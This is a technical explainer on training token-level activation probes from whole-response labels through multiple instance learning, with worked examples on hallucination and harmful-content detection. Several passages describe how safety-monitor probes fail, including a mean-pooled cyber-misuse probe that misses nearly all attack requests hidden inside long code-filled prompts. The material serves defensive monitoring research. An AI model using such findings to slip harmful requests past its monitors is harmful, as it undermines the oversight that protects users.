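# Training token-level probes from response-level labels as multiple instance learning

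## Token scores, response labels and the multiple instance setup

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that turns hidden states into a score for some property of the text, such as whether it is false or harmful, while the language model stays frozen. Developers often want a score for each token, because a long answer can be wrong in just one sentence. But the labels they can afford usually cover whole responses. Multiple instance learning is a branch of machine learning that trains on labels for groups of items when the items themselves have none. Here the group is a response and the items are its tokens.

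### Probes, logits and AUROC

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state h by a learned weight vector w and adds a constant b. The result is a logit, z = w·h + b, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe of this form to estimate, for each token, the probability that it belongs to a made-up name, date or citation. Other probes put a small neural network between the hidden state and the logit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested both types, and its findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini against cyber misuse. Both types add very little computation, since the language model computes the hidden states anyway. *Detecting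 High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes save six orders of magnitude in computation compared with monitors that are language models themselves.

Training adjusts the probe to lower a loss, normally binary cross-entropy. If the probe outputs probability p, the loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

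Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the model answers "It opened in 1936." The bridge opened in 1937, so a grader labels the response false, which counts as the positive label, 1. Real tokenizers often split a year into pieces, but treat it here as one token. The response then has five tokens, and a probe gives them these scores:

| Token | It | opened | in | 1936 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
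| Logit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

If the year had its own label, its loss would be 0.13 for a label of 1 and 2.13 for a label of 0. But the only label in the data is a 1 for the whole sentence.

Researchers mostly evaluate a trained probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning trace (the working a model writes before its answer) would end in a correct answer, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. The probe's AUROC was 0.81, so the correct trace scored higher in about four out of five random pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace.

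An AUROC can be computed over responses or tokens. Over responses, it measures detection, or how well the probe separates false answers from true ones. Over the tokens of one response, it measures localization, or how reliably the probe scores the offending span above the rest. If the year is the only offending token in the bridge answer, the probe localizes it perfectly by rank, because its logit of 2 is the highest of the five. However, a cut-off at a logit of 0.5 would also flag the full stop.

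### Why labels come by the response and users want tokens

Labeling a whole response takes little work because it requires only one judgment. For short factual questions, the grader compares the model's answer with a reference answer. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, used GPT-4.1 to grade answers to questions from four benchmarks. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini, which relied on its internal knowledge to grade long answers that had no reference. Researchers produce safety labels in much the same way. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each interaction from 1 to 10 and discarded ratings of 4 to 7 as ambiguous. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained probes using one label for each entire exchange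 between a user and an assistant.

Token labels are far more expensive than response labels. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the names, dates, citations and other entities in long answers, search the web for each, and label it as supported or not. They call the method expensive, and its labels are still noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the pipeline caught 729 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities left unchanged. A correct label can also cover too many tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token of the year is wrong, but the annotation covers the whole phrase.

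Token scores are still useful for several reasons. They can highlight the names and dates that a lawyer or doctor reading a long answer needs to check, whereas a single warning over four paragraphs of mostly true claims is not much help. They also make it possible to stop a response before it does damage. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to stream answers to users, so they needed a prediction at every token even though they had only one label per exchange. The monitor in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) likewise updates an unsafety score and a hallucination score at each token so that a developer can intervene early.

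*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between classifying a finished response, raising an alarm once a failure is under way, and warning before it begins. Only a warning leaves time to prevent the failure altogether. The paper's test case is the repetition loop, in which a model repeats itself until it hits the length limit. A rule that flags only the last token of responses that hit the limit has an almost perfect response-level AUROC, but it can never warn of a loop before it begins. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it depends on the highest token score in each response, not on where that score occurs.

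Subhnil and colleagues point out that a wrong final answer in a reasoning trace can mean that the problem is beyond the model, that another attempt would have succeeded, or that one step ruined a trace that was still recoverable. The response label is the same in all three cases, so to find the step that ruined a trace, the team had to restart the model from many points along each trace, typically 8 times per point, and count how often it still reached the right answer.

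### Bags, instances and the standard assumption

Multiple instance learning got its name from a problem in drug design. A molecule changes shape as its bonds rotate, and usually only one shape, or a few, will fit the site on a protein where the drug has to bind. Chemists can measure whether the molecule works, but not which shape made it work. In *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) studied this problem using molecules labeled by whether they smell of musk, and described each shape by 166 measurements.

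They explain the difficulty with a locksmith who has to work out what kind of key opens a supply room. Every member of staff has such a key but hands over a whole key chain without saying which key it is. Inactive molecules correspond to key chains from people in other businesses, none of whose keys open the door. In the musk experiments, algorithms that did not account for the problem did very poorly. The best algorithm, which was designed to identify the responsible shapes, predicted 89% of molecules correctly.

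Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) describe the same setting in the now usual terms. A *bag* is a labeled group of unlabeled *instances*. They applied their method to drug activity, stock selection and learning what a person looks like from a series of images. Under the *standard assumption*, a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is positive. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) write the bag label as Y = max(y₁, y₂, …), where y₁, y₂, … are the hidden instance labels, each 0 or 1.

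*Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), calls the positive instances *witnesses* and their share of a positive bag the *witness rate*. In the bridge answer the rate is one in five, if the year is the only witness. In a 300-token biography with one wrong date, it could be 1% or less. The rate strongly affects the choice of method. Ordinary supervised training is enough when the rate is high, because the response's label is correct for nearly every token. When the rate is low, the few witnesses barely change any average over the bag.

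Niu and colleagues apply multiple instance learning to language models by treating the response as the bag and its tokens as the instances. In this setup, a hallucinated response contains a few positive tokens among many negative ones. Li and Zhan (2026) apply the same setup to harmful text in *Safe Responses Matter*, arguing that a few tokens or phrases usually trigger the harm while many others stay neutral.

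Token-level probing does not fit the multiple instance setup perfectly. Ilse and colleagues assume that the instances in a bag are unordered and independent, whereas a hidden state depends on every token before it. The standard assumption can also fail, for instance when harm builds up over many tokens and no single one is harmful. Li and Zhan use a looser rule, under which a bag is harmful once "a sufficient number" of its instances are.

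Training on bags does not by itself enforce the multiple instance assumption. According to *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023), many papers from before the deep-learning period neither proved that their methods satisfied the assumption nor tried to ensure that they did. MI-SVM, a support vector machine that classifies each bag by its highest-scoring instance, satisfies it by construction. MICA represents a positive bag by a weighted mixture of its instances and does not prevent negative instances from being included.

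### What a negative and a positive label establish

Under the standard assumption, a negative response label is much more informative than a positive one. A negative label on a response of T tokens means that all T tokens are negative, which gives the probe T exact token labels, while a positive label means only that at least one token is positive. Dietterich and colleagues accordingly count a classifier as consistent with the data if it rejects every instance of every negative example and accepts at least one instance of each positive example.

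The bridge answer has five tokens, which allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of token labels. A negative response label would leave only the combination in which every token is negative. The positive label rules out only that combination and leaves the other 31, including "1936" alone, the full stop alone, and all five tokens together. This response alone gives no evidence for singling out "1936". Such evidence has to come from other responses, especially true ones that also contain "It", "opened" and "in", where those tokens must be negative.

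Whether the negative labels are exact depends on the grader. If the grader overlooks a false aside in an answer with a correct date and passes the answer, the probe trains on every token of the aside as a certain negative.

Token errors also have unequal effects when the highest token score determines a response's predicted label. In an example from Carbonneau and colleagues, a classifier that mislabels 1% of the instances in every negative bag is right about 99% of negative instances but 0% of negative bags, because one false positive makes the whole bag positive. In a positive bag, one correctly identified positive instance is enough, and errors on the other instances don't change the bag's predicted label. Two probes can therefore classify every response correctly even if only one of them marks the right tokens. The survey reports that the best classifier for bags is rarely the best for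 instances, so good detection is weak evidence of good localization.

### Pooling scores or pooling features

The probe produces an output for each token, but the label applies to the whole response, so training requires a pooling rule that turns information about the tokens into a single score for the response. Fujikawa and Sato distinguish two kinds of pooling. *Instance-based* pooling scores each token first and then combines the scores, for example by taking their maximum. *Embedding-based* pooling first combines the tokens' features into one vector for the response and then scores that vector once.

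Niu's method, HaMI, is instance-based, and its token scores can be read directly. Fujikawa and Sato's detector is embedding-based. A small network computes a set of features for every token, the response vector takes the largest value of each feature over all tokens, and a linear layer scores that vector. One feature's value may come from "opened" and another's from "1936", so the score can depend on a combination of values that no single token has.

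The main reason to pool features is to improve detection. An instance classifier has to learn without instance labels, and Ilse and colleagues note that its errors can carry over into the bag's predicted label. Instance-based pooling does give every instance a score, which can point to the instances responsible for that label. However, Ilse and colleagues warn that earlier work found the instance-level accuracy of such methods to be low. Their own method pools features with learned attention weights and uses the weights in place of instance scores.

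For a linear probe with mean pooling, the order of scoring and pooling makes no difference. The average of the logits w·h + b equals the logit of the average hidden state, and in the bridge answer both are 0. The same holds for any weighted average whose weights sum to one. The two orders are no longer equivalent when a nonlinear network follows the pooling step.

*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) scores single tokens with a classifier trained only on whole texts. The classifier, SIREN, averages selected neuron activations over a text and passes the average to a small neural network. To score a token, it skips the averaging and feeds that token's activations to the same network, with no further training. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the classifier works on an average of token-level signals. That would be enough if the classifier were linear, but SIREN's network is nonlinear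 and was trained only on averages. It may behave differently on a single token's activations, which can lie well outside the range of those averages.

The paper illustrates the transfer by showing the tokens that SIREN scores as safest and most harmful. Such checks are common in multiple instance learning. In medical imaging, the bag is a scan and the instances are its patches or slices. Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Sm*, found that researchers in this field always measured how well methods classified whole scans but mostly judged localization by looking at attention maps. Castro-Macías and colleagues blame this habit for methods that classify scans very well but locate lesions comparatively poorly.

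## What it means for a single token to be offending

To judge how well a probe localizes errors, researchers must first decide which tokens it should score highly. They have made this choice in different ways, often without stating it, and the same probe can look accurate or inaccurate depending on the choice.

### Content, onset, evidence and forecast

A *content* label marks every token in the false or harmful passage. Obeso and colleagues use this kind of label, giving each token inside an entity that entity's label and counting every other token as negative. An *onset* label marks only where the response first goes wrong. An *evidence* label marks tokens whose hidden states help determine whether the response is false or harmful, wherever the error is. A *forecast* label gives the probability that the response will turn out badly, given the text up to that token.

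Take the answer "It opened in 1936." again, and suppose that the model names a wrong year in six out of ten attempts and never corrects itself. Its last three tokens then get these labels:

| Label | What it records | in | 1936 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the token is part of the error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Onset | Whether the response first goes wrong at this token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Evidence | Whether the hidden state shows that the response is false | hardly | yes | yes |
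| Forecast | The chance of a false response, given the text so far | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The full stop is not itself wrong, and the correct answer also ends with one. But the model computes the full stop's hidden state after processing the year, so that state can contain evidence that the year is wrong. The probe in the earlier example gave the full stop a logit of 1, which is a false positive if the labels mark wrong content but correct if they mark evidence of an error. The response label is 1 under either definition, so it can't be used to determine which one the probe should learn.

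Content and onset agree in this answer only because the error is one token long. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied longer errors, with a median length of six to eight tokens. They tested signals computed from the model's output probabilities, such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated span from correct tokens with an AUROC of almost 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was barely above 0.5, probably because the rest of an invented name is predictable once the model has begun it. A detector can therefore be good at finding onsets and still miss most of the offending content. Even for first tokens, the results varied widely between responses, and Snel and Oh did not test hidden states.

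People also find it harder to agree on a failure's onset than on whether it occurred. De Negri and colleagues had a language model judge mark where repetition loops begin, then checked its work by hand. The reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the responses it had called degenerate, but kept its onset for only 74% to 92% of those.

The step where a long reasoning trace first goes wrong can mean the first invalid step or the first step that ruins the trace. These can differ because a later step may repair an invalid one. Subhnil and colleagues define the step that ruins a trace using V_t, the chance that a fresh continuation from step t reaches the right answer. They take the highest value from step t onward, V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t, and pick the first step where V*_t is at most 0.1. In their example, a trace sets out a valid approach, makes a sign error and then follows the wrong branch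 to the end, so V* drops at the sign error. A checker that judges each step by itself could flag a different step in the same trace.

Forecast labels can be high long before anything has gone wrong. De Negri and colleagues trained probes with a label that turns positive 256 tokens before a loop begins. On two of three language models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, while on the third it came after the loop had started. An early alarm is useful for stopping the generation, but it directs a reader who is looking for the error to text with nothing wrong in it. Copying the response label to every position also trains the probe to forecast. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the ideal output is then the expected final label given the hidden states so far.

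### How earlier text gets into a hidden state

The attention layers of a causal language model let each hidden state depend on its own token and all earlier tokens, but not on later ones. The state at "opened" is therefore the same whichever year follows, while the state at the full stop can depend on the whole sentence. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a milder form of this dependence in images, where overlapping patches resemble each other because they share pixels. Hidden states overlap much more, because all the text available at "1936" is also available at the full stop.

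A token's hidden state can retain much of the text before it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) trained a decoder to rebuild a sentence from only the vector at its full stop. Across seven language models, the decoder rebuilt every simple subject-verb-object sentence perfectly and typically got more than half of the more complex sentences right word for word. Other tokens carry context too. In GPT-OSS, the researchers replaced the hidden states with approximations built from explicit lists of words and their roles. The model stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy when each approximation encoded the token and everything before it, and did worse when each encoded only its own token.

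The hidden state at a full stop can also encode the model's judgment of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave a model the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true or false. They then copied in hidden states, one at a time, from a run where the city was Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". One group of influential states was at the claim's last word and closing punctuation. When they plotted states from the last word, the states sometimes clustered mainly by the word itself, so that claims ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. An error may therefore be easier to detect at the full stop than at the wrong word.

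Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found similar behavior with the sentiment of film reviews and named it the summarization motif. Removing the sentiment direction from the hidden states cut the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%, and removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 could still answer questions when the researchers zeroed almost every hidden state in a later layer except those at full stops and question marks. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at only three layers. Whether the full stop after "1936" scores high therefore depends on the model and the layer.

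### The exact-answer-token finding

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked which token a probe should read to detect a wrong answer. Earlier work had mostly used the last token of the response or of the prompt. They proposed the *exact answer tokens*, defined as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In practice, a second language model picked them out. The AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct on three sets of questions were:

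| Token the probe reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The gain was sometimes small. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the exact answer raised the AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.83.

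A probe at the end of the question predicts whether the answer will be wrong, since the model has not yet written any of it. The exact answer tokens contain the content being judged and also provide evidence about whether it is correct. But the token right after them, which is the full stop in the bridge answer, performed about as well. Orgad and colleagues also got better results from the last exact answer token than from the first, whereas Snel and Oh found the first token of an error the easiest to detect. These two results are compatible because entropy shows where the model is uncertain, while a hidden state at the end of an answer can reflect the whole answer.

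The table reports detection rather than localization, because Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position and compared that position across responses, not with the other tokens in the same response.

Finding the exact answer is also awkward outside a benchmark. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that this requires a reference answer and often an extra language model. The last token of a response isn't an easy substitute, because the response may have drifted or started repeating itself by then. The paper instead uses the last token of the first sentence. This token, often a full stop, helps detect a wrong answer but can't show which word is wrong. Multiple instance learning is attractive partly because the probe can search for a useful token itself.

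### Hard cases for the standard assumption

The standard assumption can hold in some cases where no word is offending by itself, because the hidden states also encode context. That context covers only the prompt and the preceding words, so two responses to the same prompt that begin with the same words have identical hidden states for those words, however differently they end.

A cleaning guide might recommend bleach and, two sentences later, tell the reader to add an ammonia-based cleaner to the same bucket. The mixture gives off toxic gas, but either product is harmless when used properly alone. Carbonneau and colleagues repeat a similar example from Foulds and Frank, in which desert photographs contain sand, sea photographs contain water, and only beach photographs contain both. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) notes that the label "beach" cannot apply to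 a single segment of the picture. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) gives a different rule for such problems, under which a bag is positive if it contains every required concept.

A classifier that scores each image segment in isolation and takes the maximum can't learn to recognize a beach from its sand and water, because training on desert and sea photographs lowers the scores for both, and the beach photograph has no other segments to score. A token probe can avoid this problem because the hidden state at "ammonia" can depend on the earlier "bleach". If the language model represents the combination in a form the probe can read, training would raise the score at "ammonia" or at some later token. It would probably not raise the score at "bleach", where the hidden state is the same in a safe guide that opens the same way. The positive token is then "ammonia"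 in its context, and a reader who sees only that word highlighted may not understand why.

Contradictions work similarly. Suppose a story introduces Anna as an only child and later mentions her brother. Each sentence would be fine on its own, so an annotator has to mark both or pick one arbitrarily. The probe can detect the contradiction only from "brother" onwards, because the hidden states of the first sentence contain nothing about the second. When the contradiction is about a fact, this can put the high score on the correct claim. If an answer gives the opening year as 1936 and later, correctly, as 1937, the inconsistency first becomes visible at 1937.

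An omission may leave no positive token. If a user asks when a bridge opened and how long it is, and the model answers only "It opened in 1937," a strict grader fails the answer, though every token in it is correct. A complete answer could start with the same sentence and give the length in the next one, so only the marker that ends the response distinguishes the two. If the training data omit that marker, the probe can at best predict that the model will stop too soon, or learn a shortcut such as a terse style. Annotators can assign an omission to a place by convention. For example, the labeling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) counts a significant omission as a flaw of the reasoning step that caused it.

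Retractions cause the opposite problem, where a negative response contains false content. Suppose the model writes "It opened in 1936. Sorry, it opened in 1937." and the grader passes the answer because it ends correctly. The standard assumption then makes "1936" negative, although the same token with the same hidden state belongs to a positive response whenever the model stops after the first sentence. If a response's score is its highest token score, training cannot make the probe rank the two responses correctly, because the corrected response contains every token of the uncorrected one and its maximum is therefore at least as high. Averaging the token scores can rank them correctly, because low scores on the correction reduce the average.

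How much this matters depends on how often models correct themselves. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested three chat models on wrong answers that the models could recognize as wrong when asked separately. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them on one dataset, and the lowest rate for any model was 1.5%. If graders passed every response with a retraction, then at the 26% rate, a probe trained on copied labels would do best to give these false claims an average probability of 0.74 of being offending. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which retract frequently.

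They also trained a probe to recognize true answers, and it predicted retractions better than it predicted correctness. Models tended to retract the answers it scored as false. Training on labels for the finished response could therefore lower a probe's score on the false claims that are most clearly represented as false in the hidden states, because the model tends to correct those claims later.

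Researchers who train process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning, have had to make rules for labeling errors and the steps that follow them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) acknowledges that a correct final answer can follow errors that the model later fixed, which violates its principle that one bad step makes a trace wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* keeps a flawed step labeled incorrect even if a later step repairs it. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step after an error incorrect if it builds on the error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts afresh without one. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats hallucination as a changing state of the reasoning. On that view, a token score describes the whole argument so far and should fall after a correction.

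### The case for a "neither" label

Much of a response is neither true nor false. The words "It opened in" make no claim until a year follows, and greetings and questions never make one. A probe with two classes still has to assign these tokens to one of them. In a response labeled true, they all count as negative, so a low score can mean either that a claim is true or that there is no claim. This is fine if the probe is only used to flag falsehoods, but it means a low score can't confirm that a claim is true.

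Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for classifying statements as true, false or neither according to K, what the model has learned. A statement φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold, false if P(not φ | K) reaches a threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short.

They give three reasons. First, ordinary truth probes place true and false at opposite ends of one axis, as if P(φ | K) always equaled 1 − P(not φ | K), which leaves no room for statements the model knows nothing about. Second, the labels come from human knowledge. A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but the model may never have learned anything about Bissau. A probe score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is weak. Third, they object to reading only the last token because nobody knows in advance where the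 truth signal will be. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", they expect it at "Latvia", yet last-token probes confidently classify even words like "the" and "of" as true or false.

Their method, sAwMIL, treats each statement as a bag and combines three probes, one per class, trained with pseudo-labels. They tested it on 16 language models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" class, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-class probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, even when given a way to abstain. sAwMIL classified statements more accurately and generalized better to new topics. Its directions for true and false were also far from exact opposites, which supports the objection to a single axis.

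The invented names weaken the evidence, because a probe could learn to recognize unfamiliar names instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that these stand-ins need further validation. The "neither" class also fits awkwardly with hallucination detection. If a chatbot makes up a city in answer to a real question, Obeso and colleagues would count the name as a hallucination, but the three-way scheme would label the statement "neither". A developer who adopts this third class still has to decide whether to flag some of the statements in it.

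## Giving every token the label of its response

The simplest way to train a token probe from response labels is to copy each response's label to all of its tokens and train as if someone had labeled the tokens by hand. A response of 300 tokens becomes 300 training examples with the same label. The loss is the binary cross-entropy between the probe's probability p for each token and the response's label Y, averaged over all tokens in the training set.

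Giving every token the label of its response is a standard way to train outcome reward models, which predict whether a solution to a problem will have a correct final answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training them with a cross-entropy loss on every token of the solution and then combining the token probabilities into one score. In multiple instance learning, copying each bag's label to its instances is the baseline that ignores which instances share a bag. Carbonneau and colleagues include a support vector machine trained this way among the 16 methods they compare.

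In the bridge answer, "It opened in 1936.", all five tokens are labeled 1. With the earlier logits (−2, −1, 0, 2 and 1), the token losses are 2.13, 1.31, 0.69, 0.13 and 0.31. The slope of each loss with respect to its logit is p − Y, so a training step raises the logit of "It" the most and the logit of "1936" the least. Unless the training data also included true answers that begin with the same words, training would eventually give all five tokens high scores.

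### The best possible probe is a forecaster

To see where training ends up, take all the training tokens that share some hidden state h, and let q be the share of them that come from positive responses. If the probe outputs p for this state, its average loss there is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), to zero gives p = q, so the best output is the fraction of positive responses among those in which the state occurs. This loss is proper, meaning that the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Squared error on the probability is also proper, so it gives the same best output.

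Subhnil and colleagues state the result for reasoning traces as their Proposition 1. Their probe reads the hidden states from every step so far, h₁ to h_t, and its optimum is E[Y | h₁, …, h_t], the expected final label given those states. Their label is 1 for a correct answer, but the same argument applies if 1 marks an error. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) had derived a similar result for squared error. It presents the result as an advantage, because one label per solution is enough to train a model that estimates the chance of success from any partial solution, without sampling continuations from each step.

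The proposition describes an ideal probe with unlimited data and no restriction on its functional form. A linear probe can only approximate the ideal probe's forecast. Even the ideal probe outputs the true chance of success from a given point in the response only if the hidden states retain everything in the text so far that bears on the outcome. Subhnil and colleagues did not test whether they do.

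Averaging the loss over tokens also gives long responses more weight. Suppose the training set contains one false answer of 300 tokens and one true answer of 5. If the probe's inputs carried no information, its best output for every token would be 300/305, or about 0.98. If the loss were first averaged within each response, the best output would be 0.5. The weighting makes no difference for a hidden state that identifies the exact text so far, because each response contains a given opening only once. It matters for states that recur at many positions, and it raises their scores if false answers tend to be longer.

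Predicting how a response will turn out is different from judging the text written so far. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) trained one reward model with labels for whether the finished solution reached the right answer, and another with labels for whether the steps so far were correct. The two labels differ for a sound first step on a problem that the model writing the solution nearly always fails, and for a mistake that it later corrects.

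In the earlier example, where the model names a wrong year in six out of ten attempts, the ideal forecast is 0.6 until the year and then 1 or 0. If an ideal forecast has access to all the text so far, its average over the possible next tokens equals its current value, here 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The score can rise at the error only to the extent that the error was unpredictable. If the model named 1936 every time, the forecast would already be 1 at "It", and the year would not stand out. Copied labels therefore work worst for locating the mistakes a model makes most consistently. Orgad and colleagues could predict wrong answers from the last token of the question, so hidden states do contain such early forecasts.

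The tokens after the error are also a problem. If the model never retracts the wrong year, the ideal forecast stays at 1 until the end of the response. In a 300-token biography whose only error is token 50, a perfect forecaster ranks that token above the 49 before it and ties it with the 250 after it. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC for localization is (49 + 125)/299, or 0.58.

### Responses that begin alike

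Cunningham and colleagues describe how copying a response's label to every token affects a monitor that scores the response while the model is still writing it. Two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, but only one later turns harmful. Each shared token is labelled 1 in the harmful exchange and 0 in the other. If the monitor gives that token a score of p, the combined loss is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so training moves the scores throughout the harmless opening towards 0.5.

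The cleaning guide from earlier is such a case if a second guide opens in the same way, recommends bleach, and never mentions ammonia. The opening scores 0.5 because there is one guide of each kind. With 99 safe guides for every dangerous one, it would score 0.01. Developers often train on a much higher proportion of harmful examples than they expect in real use, which raises the score of every ambiguous opening. Within the dangerous guide, the ideal scores still rise from 0.5 to 1 at "ammonia", so they rank the tokens correctly. But the higher opening score leaves a smaller gap between an innocent opening and real harm in which to set a monitor's alarm threshold.

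This also happens when the openings differ but the probe can't tell them apart. When it can, its forecast depends on clues about what comes next. If a certain kind of request usually leads to a harmful answer, the harmless first words of any answer to it will score close to 1. A linear probe has only one weight vector, and with copied labels, that vector must both predict future harm from such clues and recognize harm in the text.

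Cunningham and colleagues compared training losses on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a model. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe trained with the plain per-token loss let through the most attacks. Their best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It averaged logits over 16 tokens and used a loss that gives little weight to tokens the probe scores as harmless. The comparison tested only whether the probes detected attacks, because nobody had marked the harmful passages.

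### Averaging the scores before computing the loss

Mean pooling avoids giving each token a label. The probe computes a logit for every token, and training uses one loss per response, based on the average logit. Kramár and colleagues use a linear probe of this kind as a baseline. After training, the same weight vector can still score individual tokens.

The mean logit of the bridge answer is 0, so the response probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each token contributes a fifth of the mean, so the slope of the loss is (0.5 − 1)/5 = −0.1 for every token, whatever its score. Copied labels, with the loss averaged over the same five tokens, give different slopes:

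| Token | It | opened | in | 1936 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Slope with copied labels | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Slope with mean pooling | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The slopes add up to −0.5 in both rows. Copying the label to every token raises the logits of the lowest-scoring tokens most, which narrows the differences between tokens. Mean pooling raises all five logits equally, so the differences don't change.

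Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit, so the average of the token losses is always at least as large as the loss of the average logit. Here the two values are 0.91 and 0.69, and they would be equal only if all five logits were the same. Copying the response's label to every token therefore amounts to mean pooling plus a penalty on differences between the token logits. The penalty is appropriate for a true response, since every token should score low, but in a response with one wrong word it discourages the probe from scoring that word higher than the rest.

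Mean pooling has the opposite weakness: it makes poor use of negative labels, which are correct for every token under the standard assumption. A true answer with logits 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1 has a mean of −0.4, so mean pooling classifies it correctly despite the false alarm on its first token. Training on copied labels would penalize that token directly.

A more familiar problem with averaging is dilution. Suppose ordinary tokens have a logit of −1 and a single offending token has a logit of 9. The mean is then 10/T − 1 for a response of T tokens:

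| Tokens in the response | 5 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 1 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Response probability | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

A clean response has a mean of −1 at any length, so at 300 tokens the error shifts the mean by only 0.03. Real scores also vary, and if the logits of ordinary tokens varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 300 of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, more than the shift. In general, the shift from a fixed number of offending tokens shrinks as 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in the response, while the noise in the mean shrinks only as 1/√T. Averaging works well when offending tokens make up a constant share of the response, because the shift then stays the same as responses get longer and the noise still shrinks.

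The mean-pooled probe of Kramár and colleagues failed badly on long inputs. They trained it on short prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 13.69% of attacks in other short prompts, but 99.13% when they hid the requests in prompts filled out with whole code repositories. A probe trained in the same way, but scored at test time by the highest point of a moving average over the tokens, missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, so the token scores evidently still contained the signal that the overall mean had lost. The moving average also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean. These tests used user prompts, not model responses. Neither probe was trained on long prompts, so part of the failure may come from the change in the data.

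### When copied labels rank tokens correctly

Copying each response's label to its tokens orders the tokens correctly in a simple setting, even though most of the positive labels are wrong. In this setting, each token in a positive response is drawn independently, with probability θ (the witness rate) from the distribution of offending tokens, P₊, and otherwise from the distribution of ordinary tokens, P₋. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) writes the mixture in a positive bag as θP₊ + (1 − θ)P₋. Tokens in negative responses all come from P₋.

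Let r be the number of times more common a hidden state is among offending tokens than among ordinary ones. If half the training tokens come from positive responses, the forecast for that state works out as

q = (θr + 1 − θ)/(θr + 2 − θ).

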